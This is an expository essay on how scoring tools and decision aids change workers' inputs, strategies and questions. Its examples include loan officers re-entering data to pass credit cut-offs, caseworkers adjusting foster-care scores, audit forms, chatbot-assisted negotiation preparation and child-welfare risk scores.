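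The auditors in these experiments had a sample size in mind that felt right, and they had some professional reason to reach it through the inputs, though nobody earned a bonus for a particular size. Grant Thornton, the firm that provided Farewell's auditors, required a written justification from anyone who departed from the aid's answer by ten items or more. An auditor who instead changed an input from "substantial" to "moderate" did not have to write one.

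The revisions lost some of the information in the first answers. Auditors who assume that more of a company's controls have been tested should need smaller samples, and the correlation between assumed testing and sample size was −0.25 in the first answers and −0.18 after the revisions. The relationship only weakened over the whole group, although Farewell writes in the abstract that working backward eliminates it.

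### Repeated scoring at a European bank

The best evidence on the cut-off model comes from consumer lending. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 loan applications handled by 5,634 officers at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) using hard information alone. An officer entered the data, and the system rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. The officer could not override a rejection, but she could change the data and ask for a new rating. Officers requested 442,255 ratings, called scoring trials, or an average of 1.83 per application.

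The bank's pay rules come close to the model's assumptions. Officers' bonuses, worth up to 25 per cent of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so officers' main incentive was to get applicants past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers at least weekly. Risk managers checked a random sample of the paperwork, but nobody checked each loan as officers granted it. The official systems kept only the last trial, but one risk management system stored them all, which officers generally did not know.

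On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 trials, and those rated 15, which just failed, averaged 3.23. The cluster of extra trials then moved with the cut-off, as the model predicts. Applications first rated 11 now averaged 1.93 trials and those rated 12 averaged 2.76, while those rated 15 or worse, now further from passing, had fewer trials than before.

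The changes mostly improved the ratings. Between the first trial and the last, applications that had passed on the first trial improved by an average of 0.023 notches, while those that had failed it improved by 0.608. The improvement came from the part of the rating that covers income, expenses, assets and debts. Scores that the officer could hardly influence, such as the external credit bureau's, did not change significantly.

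In one example, on 4 May 2009, a customer applied for a loan of 4,000 euros. The officer entered existing debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900 euros. The rating was 12, and the application needed an 11 to pass. She raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, which gave an 11. Then she rejected the application herself and set the debts to 19,000, which failed again. She changed them back to 10,000 and booked the loan. The first change might have been a correction, but it is hard to find an honest reason for returning to 10,000 just after seeing that 19,000 would fail.

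One case is weak evidence about a whole bank, so Berg and colleagues looked at which customers failed to repay within twelve months. If officers were only correcting mistakes, loans with many trials should be no riskier than other loans with the same final rating.

| Loans granted | Default rate, one or two trials | Default rate, more than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, cut-off at 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
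| All ratings, cut-off at 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating of 14, cut-off at 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating of 11, cut-off at 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Within a single rating class, default rates differed significantly by number of trials only at the cut-off. When the cut-off was 14, for example, loans rated 12 defaulted at nearly the same rate regardless of how many trials they had.

These figures show that final ratings at the cut-off were too favourable, but not necessarily that officers lied. Suppose an officer has accidentally overstated both a customer's debts and his income. If she rechecks the entries only after a rejection and stops once the rating passes, she may correct the debts but not the income, leaving the rating too favourable even though her changes were accurate. Such one-sided checking could account for some of the extra defaults, but it fits less well with two other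 results. Default rates were higher when officers took less time over each trial, and also when the changes had reduced a customer's debts and costs.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the journal version published seven years later, draws the same conclusion from almost 250,000 applications. It puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year.

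### Why scoring did not make sales bonuses safe

Some economists had expected scoring to solve this problem. In the model of Inderst (2008), in *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending*, a loan officer has to find customers and also judge them, using soft information that the bank can't see. She receives a base wage *w* and a fee *f* for each loan. With probability *m* the bank finds out early that a loan is going to default, and then it pays her nothing. If she thinks a customer has a chance *d* of defaulting, she does better by approving the loan whenever

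(*w* + *f*)(1 − *md*) > *w*.

Suppose the wage is 100, the fee is 20 and the bank detects half of future defaults. The officer gains by approving anyone with less than a one-in-three chance of default. A bank that lends 1,000 euros to get back 1,100, and recovers nothing after a default, loses money on average on anyone whose chance is above one in eleven. A fee of about 5 would bring the officer's limit close to the bank's, but might not be enough to motivate her to look for customers.

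Scoring appears to remove this conflict. The officer only enters what Inderst calls hard and verifiable information, and the formula determines approval. The bank can then pay generous fees for new customers without lowering the quality of its approvals.

The bank in the European study had this arrangement, and its officers lowered the quality of approvals through the information they entered. Verifiable information is not always verified, and some facts are easier to verify than others. A salary certificate proves an income, but no ordinary document proves that a customer has no other debts. Berg and colleagues likewise note that an officer needs paperwork to add income but can reduce the recorded debts by leaving some out.

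Their evidence refutes the claim that scoring makes strong sales incentives harmless. It doesn't show that the bank would have done better by trusting its officers' judgement, because no branch in the study worked that way. Paying by volume can also do damage when officers rely on judgement. Agarwal and Ben-David studied a controlled experiment in which a bank began to pay some loan officers by volume. Those officers made 31 per cent more loans, and defaults rose by 24 per cent, although the recorded characteristics of approved borrowers had not changed. The officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information. The loans got worse without anyone needing to falsify a figure, so the bonus looks like a more basic problem than the choice between scoring and judgement.

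### Scores that set foster parents' pay

Choosing inputs to get a wanted result is harder to judge when the worker gains nothing from it and the tool is poor. In Wisconsin, caseworkers assess foster children with a 104-item questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Its designers meant it to help the people around a child talk to one another and plan care. The state also feeds the answers into an algorithm that recommends mental health services and one of five levels of foster home, and sets the foster parents' pay, which is higher for children with greater needs.

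For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years with one agency that has to use the tool, observing 80 meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Caseworkers there raised children's scores to get higher payments for foster parents, for three main reasons. First, good foster homes are scarce, and a family that feels underpaid may give the child up, which usually means another disruptive move. Second, the caseworkers thought the ordinary rate was too low. Third, some foster parents pressed for more. One supervisor said that a family that had received 1,500 dollars for the last child would demand the same for the next one.

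*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account from the same setting, shows that this had become ordinary. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and half said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues how to adjust the scores.

The tool's design gave staff reasons to edit the scores. CANS covers a child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One child went into a severe crisis every year around the holidays, when a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff knew the crisis was coming but had nowhere to enter it, so they edited the scores in advance. The state also recalculates pay every six months, so foster parents who help a child recover earn less.

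Saxena and Guha prefer to call this "repair work", because caseworkers do extra work to make a faulty system work for families. The term seems fair for the child with the yearly crisis, but less convincing for the family holding out for 1,500 dollars, where the caseworker is giving in to pressure and the money goes to the families who push hardest.

Even well-meant changes had side effects, because the same answers determine all three recommendations. Some children were sent to services they did not need. Staff also altered scores when residential centres had no room, so that a child with severe needs could go to a group home or foster family that was not equipped for them. The state's records would then presumably understate its shortage of residential places.

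The evidence is what staff at one agency said and did in front of a researcher, so nobody knows how many scores they changed or by how much. Statistical evidence like that from banks would be harder to produce here. If pay rises steadily with need, caseworkers have a reason to raise scores all along the scale, and there is no cut-off around which changed scores would cluster.

### Changing the patient instead of the record

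Workers in all these cases changed a description, but people sometimes change the thing being described. In October 2018 the American transplant system went from three priority levels to six for adults waiting for a heart. A patient's level depends heavily on their current treatment, on the assumption that doctors reserve the most drastic support for the sickest people. Patients with a balloon pump in the aorta usually qualify for the second-highest level. Patients on high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat could previously reach the top level but now usually qualify for the third.

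After the change, hospitals used balloon pumps for a much larger share of the patients they were preparing for transplant. The records were accurate, because these patients really did have the pumps. But a pump can cause bleeding and damage the leg's blood supply, and a patient who receives one mainly to gain priority over others takes on those risks.

Patients with pumps now get hearts sooner, so their share among transplant *recipients* would have risen even if no doctor had treated anyone differently. Data on everyone who joins the waiting list are a better guide to whether doctors changed their treatment. The new rules may also have changed which treatment is best. A balloon pump usually keeps a patient in hospital, which is easier to tolerate for a few weeks than for a year, and the new priority level shortened the wait. A doctor could choose the pump in good faith because the priority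 it brings makes it the better plan.

The transplant rules relied on a connection between drastic treatment and severe illness, and that connection weakened once treatment determined priority. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed more generally that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

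The law describes a tendency that varies in strength. In the volume-pay experiment Agarwal and Ben-David studied, the bank's model of defaults lost all its predictive power, but in the Indian experiment, inflated ratings still predicted default strongly. At the European bank, the damage was mostly at the cut-off.

It also matters whether the measured fact causes the outcome or merely accompanies it. A borrower who pays off 13,000 euros of debt to pass the cut-off becomes a safer borrower, which is good for the bank. If the loan officer just deletes that debt from the form, the risk doesn't change. A balloon pump is somewhere in between, since it supports a failing heart but doesn't make one patient's need for a transplant greater than another's.

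### When working backward repairs a tool

The case for repair rests on five premises:

1. The tool leaves out a fact that matters to the decision, or gives it the wrong weight.
2. The worker knows the fact and can judge its importance better than the tool does.
3. She has no workable way of bringing it in openly.
4. The altered entry moves the result in the right direction and by about the right amount.
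5. The false entry does less harm elsewhere than it does good here.

If all five hold, the worker gets a better outcome by altering the entry than by filling in the form honestly.

Suppose a father ties for the last flat with a mother who lives in her parents' spare rooms, and he needs it more urgently. The housing officer can put him ahead by typing 15 months instead of 14. That one false month will probably mislead nobody. But if another officer handles the mother's case and also types 15, the families tie again and both records are wrong.

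The case of the child with the yearly crisis clearly meets the first two premises. The fifth is doubtful, because a higher score may also send the child to unsuitable services. In the auditors' case, the second premise is the weak one. An experienced auditor may know that a sample of 50 is excessive for a dull account, but Farewell points out that people tend to trust small samples too much, and an aid exists partly to correct this.

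Loan officers could make the same argument. An officer who has met a customer might know that he is more reliable than his debts suggest, and enter a lower figure for them so that his loan is approved. If she were right, the altered rating would predict repayment better than the original. Berg and colleagues tested this by relating defaults to both the first rating and the change from the first rating to the last. Only the first rating predicted default. Officers may have been right about some customers, but on average their changes did not help predict who would repay.

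The direction of the changes also helps show why a worker made them. A worker with real private information should sometimes have bad news about an applicant who passes, and make that applicant look worse. If almost every change helps a rejected applicant, the worker is probably responding to the rejection. Customers don't become more reliable at the end of the sales year, so if officers make more changes then, especially those with poor sales, this suggests that they are trying to earn the bonus.

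Later outcomes are less useful for judging an altered score when the decision itself affects them. Suppose a caseworker exaggerates a child's needs, the foster parents receive more money, and the child stays with them for years. The placement succeeded, but the score was still a false description of the child. To judge the alteration, a researcher would need to assess the child's needs independently, compare the placement with those of similar children whose scores nobody had raised, and weigh the unnecessary services against any benefit. In housing, the researcher would also need to find out what happened to the families who were refused, and the city may never hear from them again.

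All of these tests need the original entry as well as the final one. The European bank's official records would have shown only a customer with debts of 10,000 euros and a rating of 11. The earlier entries of 23,000 and 19,000 were kept only in the one system that stored every trial, which the bank's risk managers had rarely used.

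## Changing the steps of a decision

Even a worker who fills in every field honestly may decide differently because the tool makes some ways of reaching a decision much quicker than others. The housing officer is allowed to meet the twenty-five households outside her top fifteen, but that would take weeks, whereas she can use the ranking she already has immediately.

Ranking the households before meeting any of them affects who gets a flat. Suppose three of the forty households have an urgent problem that no field covers, like the father's Friday deadline, and that these problems are unrelated to the score. She could hear about all three if she met everyone, but if she meets only fifteen households, her chance of meeting all three is under 5 per cent, and on average she misses about two.

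### Weighing accuracy against effort

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) offers an explanation for why people change methods like this. It treats the choice of a decision strategy as a trade-off, mainly between mental effort and the chance of picking the best option. People know several strategies and switch between them as the problem changes. For example, they take more shortcuts when there are more options.

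Two strategies come up repeatedly in this research. In weighted adding, a person multiplies each fact about an option by its importance, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. In elimination by aspects, the person starts with the most important fact, removes every option that falls below a minimum on it, then moves to the next fact until one option is left. Weighted adding lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas elimination rules out a household that narrowly misses the first minimum, however bad its other problems are.

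*A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) measured the effort each decision strategy takes by breaking it into elementary steps, such as reading a figure or multiplying two numbers. Seven adults were trained to choose among job candidates using six strategies, on a screen that revealed one figure at a time. With six candidates and four ratings for each, weighted adding requires 48 readings, 24 multiplications, 18 additions and 5 comparisons. Weighted adding took people 154.5 seconds on average, while elimination by aspects took 31.

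The theory fits in one line. If a strategy finds the best option *A* per cent of the time and takes *E* seconds, and a person will spend *v* seconds to gain one percentage point of accuracy, she picks the strategy with the highest value of

*vA* − *E*.

A tool changes *E*, and it usually changes it more for some strategies than for others.

Suppose the housing officer has one flat, six households and four facts about each. Weighted adding finds the neediest household 90 per cent of the time and elimination finds it 70 per cent of the time. She is willing to spend up to 7 seconds for each extra percentage point of accuracy. The times for doing each method by hand are those that Bettman and colleagues measured, and the other numbers are invented. One tool could offer a filter that cuts elimination to 5 seconds. Another could calculate the weighted totals, which would cut weighted adding to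 10 seconds.

| | Weighted adding | Elimination by aspects | She uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 630 − 154.5 = 475.5 | 490 − 31 = 459 | Weighted adding |
| With the filter | 630 − 154.5 = 475.5 | 490 − 5 = 485 | Elimination |
| With the calculator | 630 − 10 = 620 | 490 − 31 = 459 | Weighted adding |

The filter removes no method and makes nothing slower, but the neediest household's chance of getting the flat falls from 90 to 70 per cent. The officer is slightly better off by her own reckoning. But *v* measures how much of her time she will give up for accuracy, and the household might value accuracy much more than she does.

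A filter won't always have this effect. If she valued each point of accuracy at 8 seconds, the extra accuracy of weighted adding would be worth 160 seconds to her. Even an instant filter could save only 154.5 seconds, so she would keep using weighted adding. *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice* (2000) argues more generally that saving effort alone is not enough to change people's strategies.

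Shortcuts can also be the better choice. In computer simulations by Payne and colleagues, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than weighted adding when time was short, though no single shortcut did well on every kind of problem. Weighted adding probably did worse because a person who runs out of time halfway through has looked at only some of the options. An officer with ten minutes for forty files might therefore serve the households better with a filter than with a careful calculation she can't finish.

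### Experiments with redesigned tools

Peter Todd's 1988 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, tested whether people adapt their strategies in this way. Participants, some with a computer aid and some without, thought aloud as they chose among several options so that Todd could identify the strategy each person used.

Participants chose from five or ten options in the first experiment and from ten or twenty in the second. People with the aid used different strategies from people without it, and the difference was stronger in the second experiment, where almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it used a conjunctive strategy, taking one option at a time and checking each of its features against a minimum. The aid did not significantly change how much information people processed in either experiment.

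For the third experiment, Todd redesigned the aid to give more help with a strategy that adds up the differences between options, and less help with elimination. People adapted again, and there was some evidence that they would use the more thorough method if the aid made it easy enough.

In the first two experiments, the tool changed the order in which people worked. The experiments don't show that it made careful people careless, because both groups were using shortcuts. A housing officer using a conjunctive strategy goes through the files one household at a time, while an officer using elimination goes through them one fact at a time. The first officer has the family's whole file in front of her when she rejects it. The second, filtering on income, may reject twenty families without opening a file.

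Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, concluded from three experiments that people adapt their strategies to the available aids so as to reduce effort. This casts doubt on the assumption that people use such tools only to make better decisions. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, note that studies of decision quality had not supported designers' expectation that people with more computing power would analyse problems in more depth.

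Designers can use the same account to set a goal. *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence* quotes Todd and Benbasat's central proposition from 2000 that an aid should improve decisions if it makes the more accurate strategy at least as easy as the cruder one. In the housing example, the calculator meets this condition but the filter doesn't. To apply the proposition, designers need to know which strategy is more accurate, which may be harder to establish for housing need than for a choice in a laboratory.

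### Restrictiveness and guidance

The filter left every method open to the officer, but many tools don't. In *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, Silver (1988) pointed out that decision-support systems rule out some ways of reaching a decision, although people usually think of them as expanding what a manager can do. In an experiment, people used three systems and ranked them from most to least restrictive. Their rankings were significantly alike but also differed substantially, so a designer can't assume that everyone will find the same system equally restrictive.

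Silver's later work added decisional guidance, which is help in choosing a strategy or carrying it out. The city's software is restrictive if it hides the ranking until the officer has recorded a meeting with every household, and it gives guidance if it shows the ranking but lists the households she hasn't met. In the effort model, restriction makes the effort a method requires infinite, while guidance reduces the effort for one method and leaves the others unchanged. Todd and Benbasat's 1999 paper, *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, explains how designers can use both to steer people towards better strategies.

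A tool that restricts how people decide is a particular problem when its list of considerations is incomplete, as it nearly always is. Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, compared more and less restrictive versions of a computerised aid in an experiment on internal control, the safeguards a company uses against error and fraud. People tend to concentrate on the problems an aid prompts them to consider and neglect others. The more restrictive version made this worse, leaving its users less able to identify problems it did not prompt. Seow attributes this to the aid's built-in rules, which force people to adapt their own process to match it.

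This could happen in the housing office if the software opened one field at a time and closed the file after the fifth. The officer would ask five questions in order, and the father would never mention his sister. If all five fields were on one page, she might let him talk and fill them in as she listened.

Seow compared two aids, so the results don't show that people with a restrictive aid do worse overall than people with none. A checklist that makes an accountant miss one unusual problem may still remind her of several ordinary ones she would have forgotten. Whether using it is worthwhile depends on how serious the unusual problems are.

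People's preferences might make the effect worse. Mălăescu and Sutton (2015), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on cognitive load, perceived usefulness*, found that the people most susceptible to domination by decision aids were also the most willing to adopt a restrictive one that saved them effort. If an office makes such a tool optional, the staff who choose it may be those least likely to look beyond its prompts.

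### Forms that already contain an answer

Auditors often work on forms that their firm has already filled in with last year's answers. They can change any answer, so the forms are not restrictive, but keeping an answer takes no action.

In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) asked 111 junior auditors from several firms to rate 19 risks at a client from 1 to 5. Eight risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five were unchanged. Some auditors received a form containing last year's ratings and evidence. The others received a blank form and could look up the same information in a separate file.

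Half of each group also read an instruction from their firm to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. The firm explained that this mattered because correctly raising a rating makes the team more likely to catch a serious error in the accounts, and correctly lowering one saves hours of work.

| Average number of correct ratings | Pre-filled form | Blank form |
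|---|---|---|
| 14 changed risks, no instruction | 7.39 | 9.82 |
| 14 changed risks, with instruction | 9.26 | 10.11 |
| 5 unchanged risks, no instruction | 4.57 | 3.14 |
| 5 unchanged risks, with instruction | 4.48 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with pre-filled forms caught 53 per cent of the changes, compared with 70 per cent for those with blank forms. But auditors with pre-filled forms correctly rated 91 per cent of the unchanged risks, compared with 63 per cent for those with blank forms. If these rates held for any mixture of risks, the blank form would produce more correct ratings only when more than about 62 per cent of the risks had changed. In the experiment 74 per cent had changed, which is probably a lot for one year at an ordinary client.

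However, counting correct ratings treats all mistakes as equally serious, which an audit firm shouldn't do. An auditor who misses a rise in risk may test too little and overlook a serious error, while raising a rating needlessly mostly wastes time. A firm that worries more about missed errors could reasonably prefer the blank form even at a steady client.

Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why auditors keep last year's rating when it is pre-filled. They may take the pre-filling as a sign that the firm finds that rating acceptable. They may expect to regret wrongly changing the rating more than wrongly keeping it. Or they may want to avoid the work of comparing alternatives. The experiment gives some support to the first and third reasons. Pre-filling did more harm among auditors who thought it acceptable to keep the old rating when unsure, and among those who cared less about accuracy.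 Auditors' answers to the questions about regret predicted nothing, possibly because the questions also captured worries about going over budget.

The instruction significantly helped auditors with pre-filled forms. The evidence that it helped them more than auditors with blank forms is weaker (one-tailed *p* = 0.063), so the instruction may have reduced the harm without removing it. In an earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter, reminders to be sceptical and not to rely on previous audits had failed. The newer instruction also made the job easier, since an auditor who suspected a rise no longer had to decide whether a 3 should become a 4 or a 5.

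### Splitting up the work for a language model

The designer of a form divides the decision into parts before the worker sees it, but a worker who uses a chatbot has to do this herself. If the housing officer opens a chatbot beside her forty files, she has to decide whether to ask for a summary of each file, a comparison of two families or objections to her planned ranking. She must also phrase the request, supply the files and the city's rules, and judge whether the reply is good. These steps are all new, and she may not do them well even if she makes good housing decisions.

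In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this problem with 800 people recruited online. Participants had 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation on behalf of a fictional aid organisation. The organisation wanted to bring food into a refugee camp where a militia commander controlled access. The commander wanted his guards to run the distribution and his men to receive rations, and the organisation could accept neither. The facts were scattered over 15 documents totalling nearly 7,000 words, some of them contradictory.

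Participants worked in one of four ways:

- **No AI.** They had the documents and a notepad.
- **Chatbot.** They also had an assistant that had already received all the documents.
- **Completed analysis.** They had the assistant and a preparation sheet that AI had filled in beforehand. It covered what each side wanted and why, where they agreed and clashed, and what deal might work.
- **Step-by-step analysis.** They had the assistant and the same sheet, but empty. As they talked to the assistant, software entered the results in the matching parts of the sheet, and they could accept or reject later changes. The screen also pointed out one part that still needed work.

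Participants then lost access to the documents and answered questions about the case using their notes, sheets and chat records. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points that a good answer to each question should contain, and a language model counted how many of these points each participant covered. The researchers had checked the model's marking against the negotiators' own.

| | No AI | Chatbot | Completed analysis | Step-by-step analysis |
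|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 181 | 260 | 206 | 153 |
| Average coverage of the case | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of the risks of their own proposal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Used the assistant at all | – | 81.9% | 62.6% | 90.8% |
| Of these, asked for help with reading | – | 79.3% | 49.6% | 48.9% |
| Of these, asked it to compare the two sides | – | 29.6% | 21.7% | 61.9% |
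| Of these, asked it to check or challenge a claim | – | 10.3% | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Sense that the work was their own (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

Taken together, the three groups with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of the case than the group without it. The two groups with a sheet covered 2.36 percentage points more than the chatbot group. Both differences are statistically significant but small, and even the best group covered only a third of the case. AI helped people most with the commander's aims, the common ground, the main conflicts and the range of issues in their proposed deal. It did not significantly improve their coverage of their own side's aims or limits.

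Most of the sheet's advantage came from the people who built it step by step. Those who received it complete scored only one point higher than the chatbot group, which only weakly supports giving people a finished analysis. The two versions of the sheet differed by 3.19 points, but this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 6.52).

The versions differed much more clearly in what people asked for. Chatbot users mostly wanted help with reading, and often sent a passage from a document without a request. People building the sheet step by step were far more likely to ask about the commander's motives, compare the two sides or work on a strategy. People with the completed sheet made these last three kinds of request less often than chatbot users, presumably because the sheet already contained an analysis.

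The effort account would predict some of this. Sending a highlighted passage takes a couple of clicks, whereas asking where two parties' interests overlap requires a person to think of the question first, unless an empty box labelled "shared ground" supplies it. But the interfaces also differed in smaller ways that could have influenced the requests. Only the chatbot group's tutorial taught users to copy passages to the assistant. The step-by-step version also pointed out gaps, so its users may have asked broader questions because of those hints rather than because the sheet started empty.

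Experience did not help people use the chatbot. Among those working without AI, people with more negotiating experience prepared better, scoring 2.6 points higher for each step on a four-step experience scale. With AI this advantage disappeared, and experienced people asked the chatbot for no wider a range of things than beginners did. Apparently they knew how to negotiate but not what to ask the chatbot for. In ordinary work they would also have had to find and supply the documents, which the researchers had done for them.

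AI also failed to help people foresee what could go wrong with their own proposals. It seems likely that few people thought to ask about these risks. Requests to check or challenge a claim were also rare, at 72 of 2,992 messages. The preparation sheet covered the other eight scored topics but left out risks. That omission is a less likely explanation, because the chatbot group had no sheet and still did no better on risks than people without AI. The sheet also didn't lower anyone's score on risks.

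There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, the analysis included only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates ranged from 45 per cent in the groups with a sheet to 55 per cent in the chatbot group. If people who struggled with the sheet were more likely to give up, the results of those who remained would overstate its benefit. Second, the sheet closely matched the test, and people could consult it while answering. Ma and colleagues measured how much of the case people could write down, but did not have them go on to negotiate with a commander.

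### Judging before or after seeing the answer

Workers who use a tool that gives an answer can form their own view first or look at the answer first. The usual argument for forming their own view first is that two independent opinions are more useful than two opinions when one has influenced the other.

Suppose the officer and the tool each estimate a household's chance of sleeping rough within a month, and each has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If she takes the average of the two estimates, its typical error is

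10 × √((1 + *r*) / 2),

where *r* is the correlation between her errors and the tool's. If she judges first and their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the average is off by about 7 points. If she looks first and drifts towards the tool's figure, *r* might rise to 0.8, and the average is off by 9.5. She has then done her own assessment for almost no gain in accuracy.

The calculation assumes that looking at the score first doesn't improve her own estimate, but it may well do so. A surprising score could make her notice that she has misread the income figure. Looking first also saves time, which she could spend on the cases where she and the tool are most likely to disagree.

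Some designs make people commit to an answer before they can see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested one of these, along with other ways of making people stop and think, and found that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. For written work, Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026), cited by Ma and colleagues, associate passive use of AI text with less confidence, ownership and meaning than writing a draft and asking AI to refine it. People can have these feelings about their work even when their decisions are poor.

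The audit forms allow a more direct comparison because the researchers knew the right answers. Seeing last year's rating already on the form helped auditors when it was still right and hurt them when it wasn't. A current recommendation from a good model will be right more often than an old rating in a year of upheaval, which is a reason to let workers see it before they judge. But workers add most when the tool is wrong, and seeing its recommendation first hurts their judgment in those cases. An office could have staff judge first only in cases where the tool is known to do badly, if it can identify them beforehand.

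### Structure and freedom

Seow's results give professionals a good reason to object to tools that tell them how to reach a decision, but people in these experiments did not do their best when left entirely free. Auditors with pre-filled forms could edit any rating, yet they missed nearly half the changes. An instruction that narrowed their task raised their success rate from 53 to 66 per cent. Chatbot users could have asked for any kind of analysis, but most asked for help with reading.

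More structure doesn't necessarily make people feel less free. Ma and colleagues asked participants how much control they had over their preparation and whether the system had constrained them. The averages for all four groups fell between 5.04 and 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Participants' sense that the work was their own did decline, and was lowest among those who had built the sheet step by step. They had directed the work, but AI had written much of the text.

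A feeling of control is limited evidence that people have it, since they may not miss an option that never occurred to them. The participants also had little to lose from a fixed structure. Everything they knew about the camp came from the same 15 documents the AI used, so they had no private information for the sheet to leave out. The housing officer has plenty of private information, and a list of headings could lead her to leave out the remark about the locks, even if it also reminded her to ask about health.

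The officer would lose less if she could change the list herself. Ma and colleagues point to DISCERN, a tool in which line managers build and revise their own criteria for a workplace decision as they learn more about it. With a similar tool, the officer could add a heading for the date by which a family must leave as soon as the first applicant mentioned one, and then ask the other thirty-nine applicants about it.

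## Changing what counts as evidence and what is being decided

A new heading prompts the housing officer to ask about a deadline, but she still has to decide how much the answer matters. A tool can also influence how she weighs evidence. For example, it could lead her to give more weight to months without a home while still asking who would suffer most. The ranking changed her task more drastically by replacing that question with who has been homeless longest.

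The two changes need different corrections. An officer who relies too much on the number of months as evidence of suffering will do better once someone shows her that it predicts suffering poorly. This won't help an officer who has changed her question, because she now wants to know the number of months itself.

Researchers have used randomised trials and recordings of team meetings to study how scores affect the judgement of American child protection workers. When someone reports a concern about a child to a hotline, workers either "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Several counties show workers a score from 1 to 20 based on the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years, but the workers mainly want to know whether the child is safe.

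### Harm, removal and help

Child welfare agencies predict whether a child will be removed from home because they can't observe harm directly. *Better Together?* describes foster care placement as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. But removal also depends on what the agency does. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed or interviewed 13 workers in Allegheny County, which has used a screening tool since 2016. One hotline worker pointed out that the agency's involvement itself raises the chance of removal, since nobody else can remove a child.

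Allegheny's first tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and workers saw whichever of the two scores was higher. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, so a child in no danger could get a high score. The county later dropped this second prediction. Its Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

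Workers must also apply a legal test to each new report, which the tool does not factor in to its score in the Colorado county studied in *Better Together?*. Workers there have to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has a low score and no history with the agency. They should not investigate a report that doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines it, even if the child has a long history and a high score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, note the same mismatch in a large western county.

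A high risk of harm does not mean that a visit would help. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm, which a visit would lower only to 38 per cent because a social worker already sees the family every week. Another has a 15 per cent chance, which a visit would lower to 5 per cent. Visiting a hundred children like the first would prevent two cases of harm, while visiting a hundred like the second would prevent ten, so a worker with one investigator to send should choose the second child despite the lower risk.

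Managers sometimes want workers to base their decisions on the outcome that the tool predicts. Allegheny's designers chose a two-year horizon so that workers would look beyond immediate danger. Some workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met thought it wrong in principle to screen reports by long-term risk. Others were willing, but didn't know how to use a two-year forecast in a decision about today. Neglect can cause harm slowly, so the county may have chosen the better basis for screening.

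Few workers seem to have adopted the tool's question. Most said that the score played a minor part in their decisions, but some still followed high scores. They knew that an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the tool, and a few sent investigators to families they thought were safe so as not to stand out. One call screener, who had said that the score had never changed a recommendation, switched to recommending an investigation while a researcher watched, because the score was high. Workers who do this have not changed their minds about the child, so a researcher who looked at their decisions without interviewing them could wrongly conclude that they had adopted the tool's question.

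### Prediction and the value of outcomes

Even a perfect forecast of harm would leave workers with a choice to make. Agrawal and colleagues, the economists who separate prediction from decision, reserve the word "judgment" for working out how much each outcome is worth. Suppose that missing a case of harm is *m* times as bad as a needless investigation, and that *p* is the chance of harm. If an investigation would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

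*pm* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 / (*m* + 1).

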